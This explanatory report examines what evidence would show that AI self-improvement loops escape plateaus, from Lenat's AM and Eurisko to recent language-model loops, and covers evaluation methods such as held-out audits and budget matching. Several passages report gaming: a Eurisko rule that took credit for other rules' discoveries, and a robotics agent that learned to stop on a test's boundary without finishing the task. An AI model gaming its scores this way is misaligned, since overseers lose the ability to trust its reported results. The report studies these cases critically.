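# What evidence would show that a learned self-improvement loop has escaped the plateau of symbolic programs

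## The symbolic plateau and the parts of a self-improvement loop

A self-improvement loop is a process that proposes changes to a system, scores them, keeps some, and starts the next round from the changed system. AI researchers have built such loops since the 1970s. The early ones worked on symbolic programs, which consist of explicit rules and definitions that a person can read and edit. They made quick gains and then stalled. Current loops work on learned systems. In some, a language model (a neural network trained to continue text) trains on whichever of its own answers pass some check. In others, an agent built around such a model rewrites its own code. These loops also make quick gains, but it is hard to establish whether they can keep improving or will stall at a different point, because a loop that will soon stall can look the same for many rounds as one that won't.

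The standard examples of the early pattern are AM, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat finished at Stanford in 1976, and Eurisko, his successor to it. Lenat changed his mind about why AM had stopped making progress, and his two explanations suggest different things to look for in a modern loop.

### What AM did

Lenat's program AM explored elementary mathematics. It produced definitions and conjectures about how they were related, but no proofs, because Lenat gave it no notion of proof. According to *AM* (Lenat, 1976), the program started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as union and equality, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, that Lenat wrote by hand. The starting concepts did not include numbers. Each concept was a record with about two dozen slots, most of them blank at the start, for information such as its definition, examples, generalizations and estimated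 worth.

AM kept its tasks on a single list, the agenda. Each was small ("fill in examples of sets") and had a list of reasons for doing it and a priority computed from those reasons. AM repeatedly took the highest-priority task, gathered the heuristics attached to the concepts involved, and ran them. A heuristic could fill a slot, create a new concept or add a task to the agenda. AM had no target theorem and no condition for success.

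One of AM's heuristics proposed generalizing any concept with very few examples. Hardly any of the pairs of sets AM tested were equal, so this heuristic led it to loosen the equality test. One looser version was "has the same size as", which led to the natural numbers. In a run of 256 tasks that Lenat lists, AM reached numbers at task 44 and multiplication at task 57. It later conjectured that every number has a unique factorization into primes and that every even number above two is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture).

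Lenat reported the next year, in the conference paper *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour. His thesis gives a more modest count. AM defined about two hundred new concepts. Lenat judged some 130 of them defensible, including about two dozen that were significant, and called the remaining sixty or seventy "real losers". Two ideas were new to him, but Ramanujan had already done the better one, a study of numbers with unusually many divisors, in 1915.

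AM's discoveries then became less frequent. According to Lenat, AM climbed two levels from its starting point, from sets to arithmetic and then to primes and divisibility, and its performance got worse the further it moved from the initial concepts. It made no progress on remainders, greatest common divisors or exponentiation. Sometimes it repeated steps to no purpose, for example by applying the operation "compose" to itself over and over, which produced ever longer, useless operations.

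The evidence that AM reached a real limit depends a good deal on Lenat's own account. The runs lasted only a couple of hours of processor time and usually ended in a collapse to which lack of memory contributed, so no one observed a long plateau. The case rests on the falling quality of AM's output and on Lenat's judgment that the program lacked knowledge more than computing time. Lenat describes his reported runs as unguided, yet the task list shows AM obtaining workable algorithms for square roots, factorizations and divisors from the user. Ritchie and Hanna's (1984) case study of how AI researchers report their programs found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance.

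### Two explanations, and Eurisko in between

Lenat at first blamed the heuristics he had written, which suited the concepts he had started with. The concepts that AM created had few specific rules, so it handled numbers with rules meant for objects of any kind. AM needed new heuristics for its new subjects but could not produce them. Heuristics are rarely more than "compiled hindsight", as Lenat put it, so they are difficult for anyone to write ahead of time.

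If that was the trouble, the obvious remedy seemed to be to have the program study heuristics too, and this was the plan for Eurisko. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a design in which every heuristic is a concept with slots, just as "prime number" and "set" are, so heuristics can inspect, modify and combine other heuristics. The control loop is kept in the same store, so in principle the program can edit that too.

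For years, Eurisko's edits to its own rules gave terrible results. In a later example, it generalized a rule with a good record by replacing an AND in the rule's condition with an OR. The new rule registered as potentially relevant much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and eventually kept a new rule against making that replacement. Every edit Eurisko made to its control loop caused bugs.

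These failures led Lenat to ask again why AM had worked. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), attributed its success mainly to representation, and the Eurisko paper describes the mechanism. AM stored each concept's definition as a short Lisp program that tests whether something is an instance. The test for "set of sets" checks that a thing is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a working test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Because Lisp has deep roots in mathematics, many short Lisp programs correspond to something a mathematician would recognize. AM was in effect searching the space of small Lisp programs, so it could make nearly blind edits and still find a useful concept much of the time.

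The same account explains the decline. AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and edits to code that long seldom yield anything good. Heuristics were harder to edit successfully from the start, because many had a condition or an action more than a page long. Lenat got Eurisko to work by splitting these blocks across many specialized slots. As the average piece of code shrank from sixty lines to three, the old editing operations again began to produce useful rules. But Eurisko also needed about one new kind of slot for every seven new heuristics.

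The two explanations are compatible, and Lenat still listed better heuristics among the things that could have kept AM going. But if missing heuristics were the whole problem, the early versions of Eurisko, which could edit heuristics, should have kept going, and they stalled too. This favors the representation explanation. However, that explanation came after the fact, and Lenat conceded that he was judging his programs by criteria he had drawn from them.

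Eurisko's best-known success, in a war game called Traveller, depended on human help. Players design a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules, and Eurisko's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and again, under changed rules, in 1982. The program spent 1,300 hours of processor time on the game. About every twelve of those hours, Lenat went through the output, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit and Eurisko 40 percent, and thought that neither could have won alone. He also had to protect a small core of code after one new rule earned a near-perfect score by getting itself credited with other rules' discoveries.

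The winning designs mostly exploited loopholes, so they reveal little about naval strategy. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship. Lenat (1983) made the general point in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* that a program experimenting in a simulator of Newtonian physics can rediscover or restate Newton's laws but can never get to relativity.

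In mathematics, Eurisko ran for about 500 hours. It considered a thousand concepts and kept two hundred, of which eleven were useful heuristics. None was a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had lacked. Lenat suspected that the field was already too thoroughly explored, or that he had organized the mathematical knowledge too rigidly. This result is better evidence of a limit than AM's two-hour runs, but it comes from only one program in one field.

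### What has to survive from round to round

Kenneth Haase, who rebuilt Eurisko at MIT as a program called Cyrano, thought the Lisp explanation was correct but incomplete. A good fit between code and subject explains why a discovery program starts well, but the program then keeps changing the vocabulary in which it searches. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) called a representation "tight" when small changes to the expressions give meaningful changes in what they describe. He argued that the program must preserve this tightness "over indefinitely many generations", which means each batch of new concepts has to be as easy to build on as the batch before it.

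Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, stated the condition as closure, meaning that the process that produces a program's output must also be able to use that output as input. His main example is CANONIZE, the rule that gave AM its numbers. CANONIZE took two relations, here "same size" and "equal", and looked for a function *f* such that *x* and *y* have the same size exactly when *f*(*x*) equals *f*(*y*). It found one that replaces every element of a list with the symbol T. Any list of three things becomes (T T T), and lists made only of Ts serve as numbers.

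This was AM's most important step, but AM could not repeat it. CANONIZE recognized only a handful of simple alterations to lists, such as reordering or deleting elements, and a string of identical Ts has no internal structure of that kind left to work on. The rule therefore could not handle its own output and, as Haase puts it, made itself obsolete on first use. Lenat recognized that these strings were *numbers* and gave them that name.

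Haase's closure condition, that every output of a program be a valid input to it, is necessary but not sufficient. The space of possible concepts grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so a program that meets the condition can still keep producing useless ones, and it has to get better at choosing as it goes. By 1987, Cyrano had not advanced far enough to test the idea seriously. Still, one can check closure in any loop, including one unrelated to Lisp.

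### The parts of a loop

This report divides a self-improvement loop into five parts, though one component can serve as several of them. The *proposer* generates candidate answers, tasks or changes. The *evaluator* scores the candidates, and the scores determine which are kept. The *improver* turns one version of the system into the next. The *task supply* is the set of problems the loop works on, and the *retained state* is whatever carries over to the next round.

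An excerpt that Lenat printed shows these parts in one round of AM. AM had just defined "divisors of" and computed 26 examples. The next task on its agenda, which was the task supply, was to look at numbers with very few divisors, because extreme cases are generally worth examining. The heuristics, acting as proposer, found no numbers with zero divisors, one number with one divisor (the number 1), 24 with two, and 11 with three. Those 11 were all perfect squares. AM made new concepts of the numbers with two divisors and the numbers with three. It then took the square roots of the latter and found that every root had exactly two divisors. The evaluator, a set of rules for rating interest, put the chance of coincidence below one in a thousand and raised the score of "numbers with two divisors" from 100 to 600. The improver stored the new concepts and queued further tasks about them, and the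 retained state was the larger stock of concepts and conjectures. Lenat, who was watching the run, told the program to call the numbers with two divisors primes.

Another example is a language model that trains on its own checked answers. The task supply might be 10,000 mathematics problems with known solutions. The model is the proposer and writes 64 attempts at each problem. The evaluator is a short program that compares each final answer with the key and discards the incorrect attempts. The improver is a training procedure that adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the remaining attempts more probable. The new weights are the retained state, and the next round starts from them.

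AM accumulated new concepts, but the rules that proposed them stayed essentially as Lenat wrote them. In the language-model loop, training updates the model that does the proposing, so nobody has to write new heuristics for each new subject. Training also makes many small adjustments to the weights to fit the surviving attempts, instead of cutting and pasting code that may turn out to be meaningless. There is thus a decent argument that learned loops are past both of the limits Lenat identified. They may still have other limits, since the problems, the answer key and the training procedure in the example never change.

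### Plateaus and relocated failures

A *plateau* is the point after which further rounds bring no real gain, however long the loop runs. New results alone do not count as real gain, since AM could have kept composing "compose" with itself until memory ran out. A *relocated failure* occurs when a loop gets past one old limit but stalls at another fixed part. Eurisko is an early example. It could revise its heuristics, which AM could not usefully do, but it then depended on a representation that had to keep growing and on a person to clean up every morning.

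A learned loop could stall in at least five places:

- Its pretrained knowledge, meaning what the model absorbed from its initial training text, may be the ceiling, because a problem that the model never solves in any of its attempts gives it nothing to train on.
- The evaluator may accept flawed work, such as a right answer reached by a bad argument, and past a certain point the loop may get better mainly at producing flaws of that kind.
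- The task supply may wear out once the model solves nearly every problem within its reach, and a model that writes its own problems may write easy or repetitive ones.
- Human upkeep may be doing more than it appears to, so that progress would end if people stopped discarding bad data, repairing the evaluator and adjusting settings between rounds.
- The computing budget may run out because each further gain costs more than the last, which looks like a plateau from outside even if a larger budget would have brought more.

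The pretrained-knowledge limit is less strict than it sounds, because the model can learn from rare successes. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, 64 attempts give it about a 6 percent chance of at least one success, and training on that success may make the next one more likely. The limit still holds for problems with a success rate of zero, since they give the model no successes to train on.

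People often call improvement that does not plateau "open-ended," and researchers have since proposed formal definitions of the term. A higher score can't establish that a loop is open-ended, because a fixed test has a maximum score and covers a fixed range of subjects, and a loop can reach that maximum while using up a limited stock of problems or pretrained knowledge. An open-ended loop would have to keep producing new and worthwhile results, and those results would have to make further work possible, as Haase's closure condition requires. Whichever part was limiting the loop would also have to improve along with the rest, without someone replacing it. AM's move from sets to numbers was the right kind of progress, because having numbers made it possible to ask which ones are prime. The loop would have to keep making such moves, including from starting points its designers had not prepared.

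## Which claim each kind of evidence supports

Papers on self-improvement loops nearly always report that the final system scores higher than the initial one. This is weak evidence that the loop has escaped the plateau, because a loop can improve a system and then stall. AM, for example, had a richer stock of concepts at the end of a run than at the start, but it still stalled.

Loops whose gains are meant to help produce further gains are usually called recursive self-improvement. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) sorted the claims made in studies of these loops into five types, each of which needs its own kind of experiment. They then checked how often the studies report the experiment their claims need.

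The scheme depends on keeping two measurements separate. The *development signal* is the score a loop uses to choose among changes. An *audit* is a measurement of the claimed gain that played no part in those choices. It requires *held-out tasks*, which nobody has used to train the system or to select changes, checkpoints (saved versions of the system) or settings. It also requires a grader that does not share the mistakes of the judge inside the loop.

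### The five claims

The most modest claim is that the loop made a better product. To support it, researchers test the initial and final systems on held-out tasks, with the same budget for answering. Some papers instead offer a rising development signal or a count of the changes the loop accepted. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics loop that accepted a change only after it had passed replays, paired trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task. After 123 rounds, the robot had never completed the target task. The test for reaching an object used a spherical boundary, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on that boundary. People had also repaired the surrounding code about twice for every change the loop accepted.

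The stronger claim that gains accumulate over rounds requires audits on the same tasks at each round or at scheduled checkpoints. A development score from each round is not enough, and neither is a single audit at the end. In one loop that trained a model to read electrocardiograms, the error rate on the feedback set fell from 39.6 to 21.3 percent over three rounds, while the gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points in the first round to 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third. A single audit at the end would have shown the total gain of about 16 points, but not that almost none of it came from the last round.

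Repeatability is the claim that the loop produces gains again when someone reruns it from the same start. Supporting this claim requires two or more independent runs of the whole loop, with an audit of each. Researchers often test one finished system several times with different random seeds, but this measures noise in the test and doesn't show whether the search got lucky. The developers of a loop for detecting faked medical images did rerun it, and found that the best single-run result often failed to replicate.

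Recursive self-improvement gets its name from the claim that the improver itself gets better. A swap test checks this claim by running an earlier and a later improver from the same starting system with the same budget, then auditing what each produces. A better final product is not a substitute for this test. Gains can shrink as the system nears its ceiling even while the improver gets better, and they can grow because an unchanged improver has reached a system that is easier to improve. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, similarly notes that a loop with a fixed update strategy can keep producing better agents without getting better at producing them.

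The strongest claim is compounding, which means that the improver's gains grow over time. Supporting it requires repeated swap tests in which the advantage widens, and a record of the total resources used. A reader is more likely to find weaker evidence, such as accelerating development scores or a few good rounds in a row.

A loop can meet one of these claims without meeting others that sound weaker. Its final gains may recur on every rerun without rising at every round, and a later improver may beat an earlier one even if the original run never accumulated gains. None of the five claims means that the loop has no plateau, since every experiment covers a limited number of rounds. Accumulation comes closest, but only for the rounds that someone audited. A loop with a fixed improver can make a better product and accumulate gains on every rerun. Many useful loops have a fixed improver, and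 they will still stall if the improver is what limits them.

### What published studies report

Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for titles and abstracts that contained "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, up to 17 October 2026. Of the 173 records they found, 114 described a loop that someone had run and evaluated, and they coded these from the full text. The table covers the 90 studies whose authors call their own system recursive self-improvement.

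| Claim | Experiment that tests it | Studies that report one |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | Evaluation on tasks that played no part in selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Accumulating gains | Audits across rounds or checkpoints | 27 of the 45 that make the claim (60%) |
| Gains that recur | Audits of two or more reruns | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Better improver | Earlier and later improvers from identical starts at a matched budget | 4 of the 26 that make the claim (15%) |
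| Compounding | Repeated swap tests | Not measured |

Many more studies meet looser criteria. About 90 percent report some evaluation beyond the development tasks, and 23 of the 26 that claim a better improver include a comparison. They usually compare a loop whose improver can change with one whose improver stays fixed, or compare entirely different methods. More experiments of these kinds would not settle the claim. Reruns are probably scarce because running a whole loop again is expensive. Of the 90 studies, 66 report a single run or do not give a number.

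The most direct way to detect a loop that improves only on its own score is to report the development signal and the audit for the same rounds, but only 10 studies do this. Of the 114 studies, 24 report that their own gains during development carried over to an audit only partly or not at all. This count is not a failure rate, because most studies give no figures that would reveal such a gap.

There is some reason to doubt the coding. A language-model assistant read each paper and proposed every code, citing the supporting passage. A human coder who had not seen its answers then coded 30 randomly chosen studies. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 codes, and a third reader, who did not know which codes came from whom, sided with the human on 174 of them, so the assistant got nearly a fifth of the sampled codes wrong. Chen and colleagues tightened their rules and recoded the affected items, but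 no human individually checked most of the codes outside that sample.

The field looks worse in the human-checked sample. Among its 22 studies that call their own system recursive self-improvement, 45 percent evaluate on tasks unused for selection and 14 percent (three studies) audit two or more reruns. These shares are imprecise because the sample is so small, but the 60 percent in the table is probably too high. The figure of 4 in 26 is more reliable because an independent coder went through every study that claims a better improver.

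The search also missed work on similar loops that does not use the phrase. However, a comparison set of 20 well-known works, nearly all from outside the search, shows much the same pattern, with 45 percent evaluating on tasks not used for selection and 25 percent auditing reruns. The codes record which experiments a paper reports, but not whether the results were favorable. The literature is also very young, with more than half of the 173 records appearing on or after 1 September 2026. The later studies evaluate on tasks not used for selection more often than the earlier ones (66 against 46 percent), but there are too few studies to establish a trend.

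Chen and colleagues took several of their criteria from a survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which reaches a compatible conclusion about the results themselves. Existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but nobody has yet demonstrated reliably accelerating improvement.

### Picking winners from noisy scores

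Testing on unused tasks matters because choosing the best of many noisy scores can make useless changes look like improvements. Suppose a loop starts with a system that solves half of all tasks and tries 20 changes that have no real effect, scoring each changed system on 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 100, or 5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the selected system looks about 9 points better than it is. A single useless change has less than a 3 percent chance of scoring 60 or more, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 44 percent. On 100 fresh tasks, the selected system's expected score is 50.

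Chen and colleagues work out the same effect for a loop that tries changes one at a time and accepts each one that beats the best score so far. If no change has any effect, the loop accepts change number *i* only when it has the highest of the *i* + 1 scores so far, including the starting system's, which happens with probability 1/(*i* + 1). Adding these probabilities gives an average of about 2.6 accepted changes out of 20, 4.2 out of 99 and 6.5 out of 1,000. On the 100-task test above, trying 99 useless changes produces an average apparent gain of about 12.5 points.

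Plateaus are difficult to identify from score curves. Each record is harder to beat than the one before, so even a loop that never improved anything produces a curve with quick early gains followed by a stall.

Selection can inflate a real loop's best score by less than the model predicts, because variants of one system tend to get the same tasks right and wrong, so the luckiest variant stands out less. The inflation can also be larger than predicted, because a loop that receives its test scores can adapt to those particular tasks, which the model leaves out.

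In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found the effect in programs that chain several language-model calls to solve math contest problems. Automated search methods had picked these programs by their scores on three passes through the problems. When run ten times, the programs scored lower on the same problems. On separate test problems, they all did worse than a hand-written program that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer.

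The simplest remedy is a final test on held-out tasks, as long as nobody uses the result to pick a different checkpoint. A larger development set also helps, because quadrupling the number of tasks halves the standard error. Researchers can also run a null control, running the same loop with shuffled feedback or with changes that cannot help, to measure how much apparent improvement selection alone produces. Chen and colleagues found null controls in 19 percent of the 90 studies.

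### Rules for accepting a change

A final test shows whether the total gain is real, but by then the loop may have accepted many useless changes and built on them. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents an acceptance rule called REUSE for loops that score candidates on the same tasks in every round. Such a loop can accept useless changes for three reasons. Picking the best of several candidates favors lucky ones, more rounds create more chances for error, and the proposer can use earlier scores to tailor later candidates to the quirks of those tasks. Ordinary statistical corrections for multiple tests handle the first two problems, but they assume that the candidates were designed without knowledge of the test results.

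REUSE deals with the tailoring by hiding the scores. The proposer is told only which candidate, if any, the rule accepted. It can still adapt to those decisions, but they reveal little, and one can count every possible sequence of them.

To compare a candidate with the current system, REUSE looks only at the tasks where one succeeds and the other fails. If the candidate is no better, it wins each of these with a probability of at most one half. The rule therefore computes how likely a fair coin would be to do at least as well, and accepts the candidate only if that probability is small enough. Each comparison gets an error allowance of

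δ = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × *H* × *K*]

Here α is the error the user will tolerate over the whole run, *t* is the round, *p* is the number of changes accepted so far, *K* is the number of candidates in the round, and *H* is the number of decision histories with *p* acceptances that could have led to this point. The allowances for all comparisons under all histories add up to no more than α, so setting α to 5 percent gives at least a 95 percent chance that every change REUSE accepts is a real improvement. Half of each allowance goes to the coin-flip test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain.

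In a loop that tests one candidate at a time on 2,000 tasks, REUSE requires a coin-flip probability below about 1 in 160 on the first test and below 1 in 16,000 on the fourth, after three acceptances. A candidate that fixes 60 failures and breaks 30 successes, a net gain of 1.5 percentage points, has a coin-flip probability of roughly 1 in 1,000. REUSE would accept it on the first test and reject it on the fourth.

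Sun and colleagues tried the rule on a small problem, predicting the type of forest cover from map data. A 7-billion-parameter language model proposed up to eight changes a round to the settings of a standard classifier, for 200 rounds. They called an acceptance false if the change brought no gain on 50,000 held-out examples. These are the results for 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples:

| Acceptance rule | Accepted changes per run | False acceptances | Final gain (points) |
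|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 19% | 7.04 |
| Highest score wins, editing one of the four top scorers | 14.3 | 20.7% | 6.72 |
| 5% error per candidate | 6.4 | 2% | 6.45 |
| 5% error split evenly over all tests | 1.3 | 0% | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0% | 7.02 |

The rule in the third row imitates *PACE* (2026), which keeps collecting paired comparisons until the evidence for a candidate is strong enough. The rule limits the error for each candidate, not for the whole run, so a run with 1,600 candidates could have as many as 80 false acceptances on average. The simplified version used here made four in total across 30 runs.

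REUSE clearly worked, but the crude rule of accepting whatever scores highest produced an equally good system. The false acceptances did little harm in this experiment. They lengthened the list of accepted changes and inflated the final score by about 0.4 points. The result is therefore a stronger reason to ignore counts of accepted changes than to distrust the final system. REUSE also benefited from first screening candidates on a separate development set of 20,000 examples. In ten further runs, it used the evaluation set only about four times per run.

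The guarantee holds only under conditions that many real loops would violate. The evaluation tasks must be a fresh sample of the tasks of interest and independent of the starting system, which rules out a public benchmark that the underlying model saw in training. The proposer must also never see the scores.

A strict acceptance rule can make a loop look as if it has reached a plateau. With 2,000 tasks, if two systems differ on a tenth of them, REUSE can detect a real gain of about 2.3 points on its first test. After three acceptances, the gain must be about 3.1 points for the fourth test to detect it. A loop whose real gains have shrunk to one point would almost stop accepting changes, though it could still be improving. Researchers would need a larger evaluation set before calling that a plateau.

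### The budget-matched comparison

Even a real gain on held-out tasks may come from the number of attempts a loop makes rather than from each round building on the last, because language models find better answers when they get more attempts. A *budget-matched comparison* gives an alternative the same computing and sampling budget as the loop. The alternative is usually to take many independent samples from the initial system and keep the best. If the loop does better, extra attempts alone cannot explain its gain. If it only does equally well, the gain may be real, but the same budget would have produced it without self-improvement. Only 37 percent of the 90 studies in the census match budgets in this way.

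*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied the comparison to loops that rewrite an agent's *harness*, the code, prompts, tools and memory around its language model. It used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent does by typing commands to a computer, and gave each method five attempts per task. With no test results to guide them, three models averaged 68.2 percent on a single attempt with the initial harness and 67.4 percent after five rounds of harness rewriting. They averaged 72.3 percent when each model made five independent attempts and picked the best itself.

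A better harness may have an advantage over extra sampling because it can be reused, whereas sampling must be repeated for every new task. Wang and colleagues therefore ran the loop with test results on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose a harness, and tried the chosen one on the remaining 34. The average was 63.2 percent both before and after.

Results differ on harder, less familiar tasks such as ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. When agents could revise their harness as they played, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5, against 43.3 with a fixed harness, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2, against 21.1. Every agent had 2,000 moves, so extra moves cannot explain the gains, but extra computation might, because an agent may do more work between moves. The agents also adapted to each game separately, so the result does not show that a loop can build a generally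 better agent. Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves little to gain from a better harness because a basic command line is enough for most of the tasks the models can solve.

*Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) reports that an evolved harness succeeded on 65.7 percent of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, against 64.2 percent for the original at the same budget. The two harnesses got different results on only four tasks, too few to show whether the evolved harness is slightly better or no better.

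Gideoni and colleagues compared two simple sampling methods with ShinkaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly edits programs and builds on the better ones. They tested each method on nine math problems with a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A version that also showed the model some earlier working programs, without favoring the best, matched or beat it on six. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts are uncertain.

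Their more telling result was common to all the methods. On one problem, search had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. The formulation was fixed in each loop, and the limit moved only when a person changed the formulation. This is the same kind of failure as Eurisko's, in a different part of the system, since better search did not help once the formulation had become the limit.

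Comparisons between search methods also depend on which quantity researchers hold equal. Papers on evolving programs usually give each method the same number of proposals, but proposals vary in how many tokens (the small chunks of text that language models read and write) they use. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) analyzed the logs of 600 runs, covering three evolutionary methods and five tasks. One evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the prompt includes earlier programs, while one independent sample used only 4,000 to 6,000. Matching the number of proposals therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

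At equal tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5 percent or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. The other three, with margins of 23 to 28 percent, all involved the Heilbronn problem, which is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible. With invalid programs removed, evolution's average advantage was 9 percent at equal proposals and 7 percent at equal tokens, so the choice of accounting seems to have had a smaller effect than Oved and colleagues claim. Checking the programs mattered far more in the most extreme case. One method had seemed five times as good as sampling at scheduling 300 database transactions, but its best program scheduled only three of them. Among programs that scheduled all 300, the advantage was 2 percent.

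Comparing methods at a single budget can mislead even when the budgets are fairly matched. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of evolutionary methods changes with the total budget, as does the best way to divide that budget between more runs and longer runs. On one task, the method that looked worst with one run was the best with 40. A comparison that tests for a plateau therefore has to track both methods as the budget grows. In the 600 runs, the final doubling of the number of independent samples added nothing on one task, under half a percent on two others, and under 4 percent on the rest, while the evolutionary runs were still improving.

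## Gains over many rounds without new outside data

A loop that improves only while people supply it with new problems or answers will stall when the supply ends. Audited gains that keep accumulating over many rounds without new outside data would be better evidence that a loop has escaped the plateau.

### What counts as outside data

Outside data is any information that enters the loop from elsewhere after it starts. Human labels, new problems and a stronger model's output all qualify. So do a checker's answers, even though no person writes them. For example, if a model predicts that a short program will print 9 and the Python interpreter prints 7, the model can then train on the correct output, which it had got wrong.

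The amount of information depends on how uncertain the result was. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the checker's verdict carries on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

A checker's right-or-wrong verdict provides an average of one bit of information when the model is equally likely to be right or wrong, but only 0.08 bits when the model is right 99 percent of the time. A loop that keeps posing problems the model can already solve therefore gets very little information from its checker.

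Unlike human data, a fixed checker can judge any number of answers once people have supplied it. Everything Python prints is already determined by the program and the rules of the language, so in classical information theory, running the program creates no new information. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that classical information theory gives the wrong measure for a learner with limited computing power. Such a learner's gains depend on the model as well as the data, and computation can make a fact that was too hard to work out easy to learn.

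### How search replaces data

A loop can gain even without a checker if it uses more computation than usual on each question and then trains on the result. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 yes-or-no questions. It has a 60 percent chance of answering each of 70 questions correctly and a 40 percent chance on each of the other 30, so its expected score is 54. If it answers each question 25 times and takes the majority answer, its accuracy rises to about 85 percent on the 70 questions and falls to about 15 percent on the 30, for a score of 64. Training the model on the majority answers lets it reach that score with one attempt per question. Another round raises the score to 70, where it stops because the model now gives the same answer to a question every time.

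AlphaZero is the clearest case of search producing better answers that training then makes cheap. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described it in 2017. It learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, starting from random weights and using no human games. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, *p*, and an estimate of the final result, *v*. Before each move, AlphaZero explores 800 continuations, using the network to decide which lines to follow and how good they look. The share of the search that went to each move gives a second set of probabilities, *π*, which is usually better than the network's first guess. When the game ends, the rules fix the result *z* as a win, draw or loss. Training then reduces

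(*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term moves the network's estimate closer to the actual result, the second moves its first guess closer to the search's output, and the third discourages large weights. The next search starts from the improved network, so its output is even better.

Search raised the Elo rating of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor, from 3,055 for the network alone to 5,185. In chess, AlphaZero passed Stockfish, then the strongest conventional program, after four hours and 300,000 steps of training. It won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the rest. Critics objected to the conditions set for Stockfish, but in a later match of 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155 and lost six.

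Strictly speaking, the result of each AlphaZero game is outside data, because it comes from the rules and not the network. But the rules are a short, fixed program with no mistakes to exploit, and AlphaZero always plays an opponent about as strong as itself, so it never runs out of suitable problems. These conditions are hard to reproduce outside games.

AlphaZero leveled off as well. Its chess rating rose steeply until around when it passed Stockfish, then hardly moved for most of the remaining 400,000 steps. Strong chess players mostly draw, which compresses ratings near the top, so the flat stretch may understate later progress. The network's size was also fixed. In Go, AlphaGo Zero got stronger when its developers doubled the network's depth and trained it for 40 days instead of three, which suggests that the smaller network had partly limited it.

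### Absolute Zero

Language models have no equivalent of an opponent at their own level, so researchers have tried to get one by having the model write its own problems. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, the problems are about short Python programs. The loop starts from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and the model first writes a stock of further programs without any training. Each training step then has four stages:

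1. The model sees a few earlier problems and writes different ones. Some ask for the output of a program on a given input, some for an input that would produce a given output, and some for a program that fits a set of examples.
2. Python runs each proposed program. It rejects those that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs, and it computes the answers for the rest.
3. The same model attempts the problems several times, and Python checks its answers.
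4. A reinforcement-learning procedure, which makes rewarded outputs more probable, updates the model in both roles.

The reward for a correct answer is 1. The reward for a problem is 1 minus the model's success rate on it, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. This reward is highest for problems that the model almost never solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favoring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a problem solved once and 0.5 for a problem solved four times.

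A 7-billion-parameter coding model went from 40.2 to 50.4 percent on a combined average of code and math benchmarks, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Its math average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though it had trained only on code. The combined average rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and by about 13 for a 14-billion-parameter model. On tasks like those in training, the two larger models were still improving after 200 steps, while the smallest seemed to have plateaued.

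"Zero data" refers only to the training after pretraining. All of these models had already been trained on a great deal of human code and mathematics, and that seems to matter, because the same procedure added only 3.2 points to a weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training the model to write better problems as well as solve them raised its final score by only 1.4 points compared with training it only to solve them.

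### R-Zero

Absolute Zero relies on Python as its checker, so it works only for problems whose answers a program can verify. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes the checker. It trains two copies of a model in turn, a Challenger that writes math questions and a Solver that answers them.

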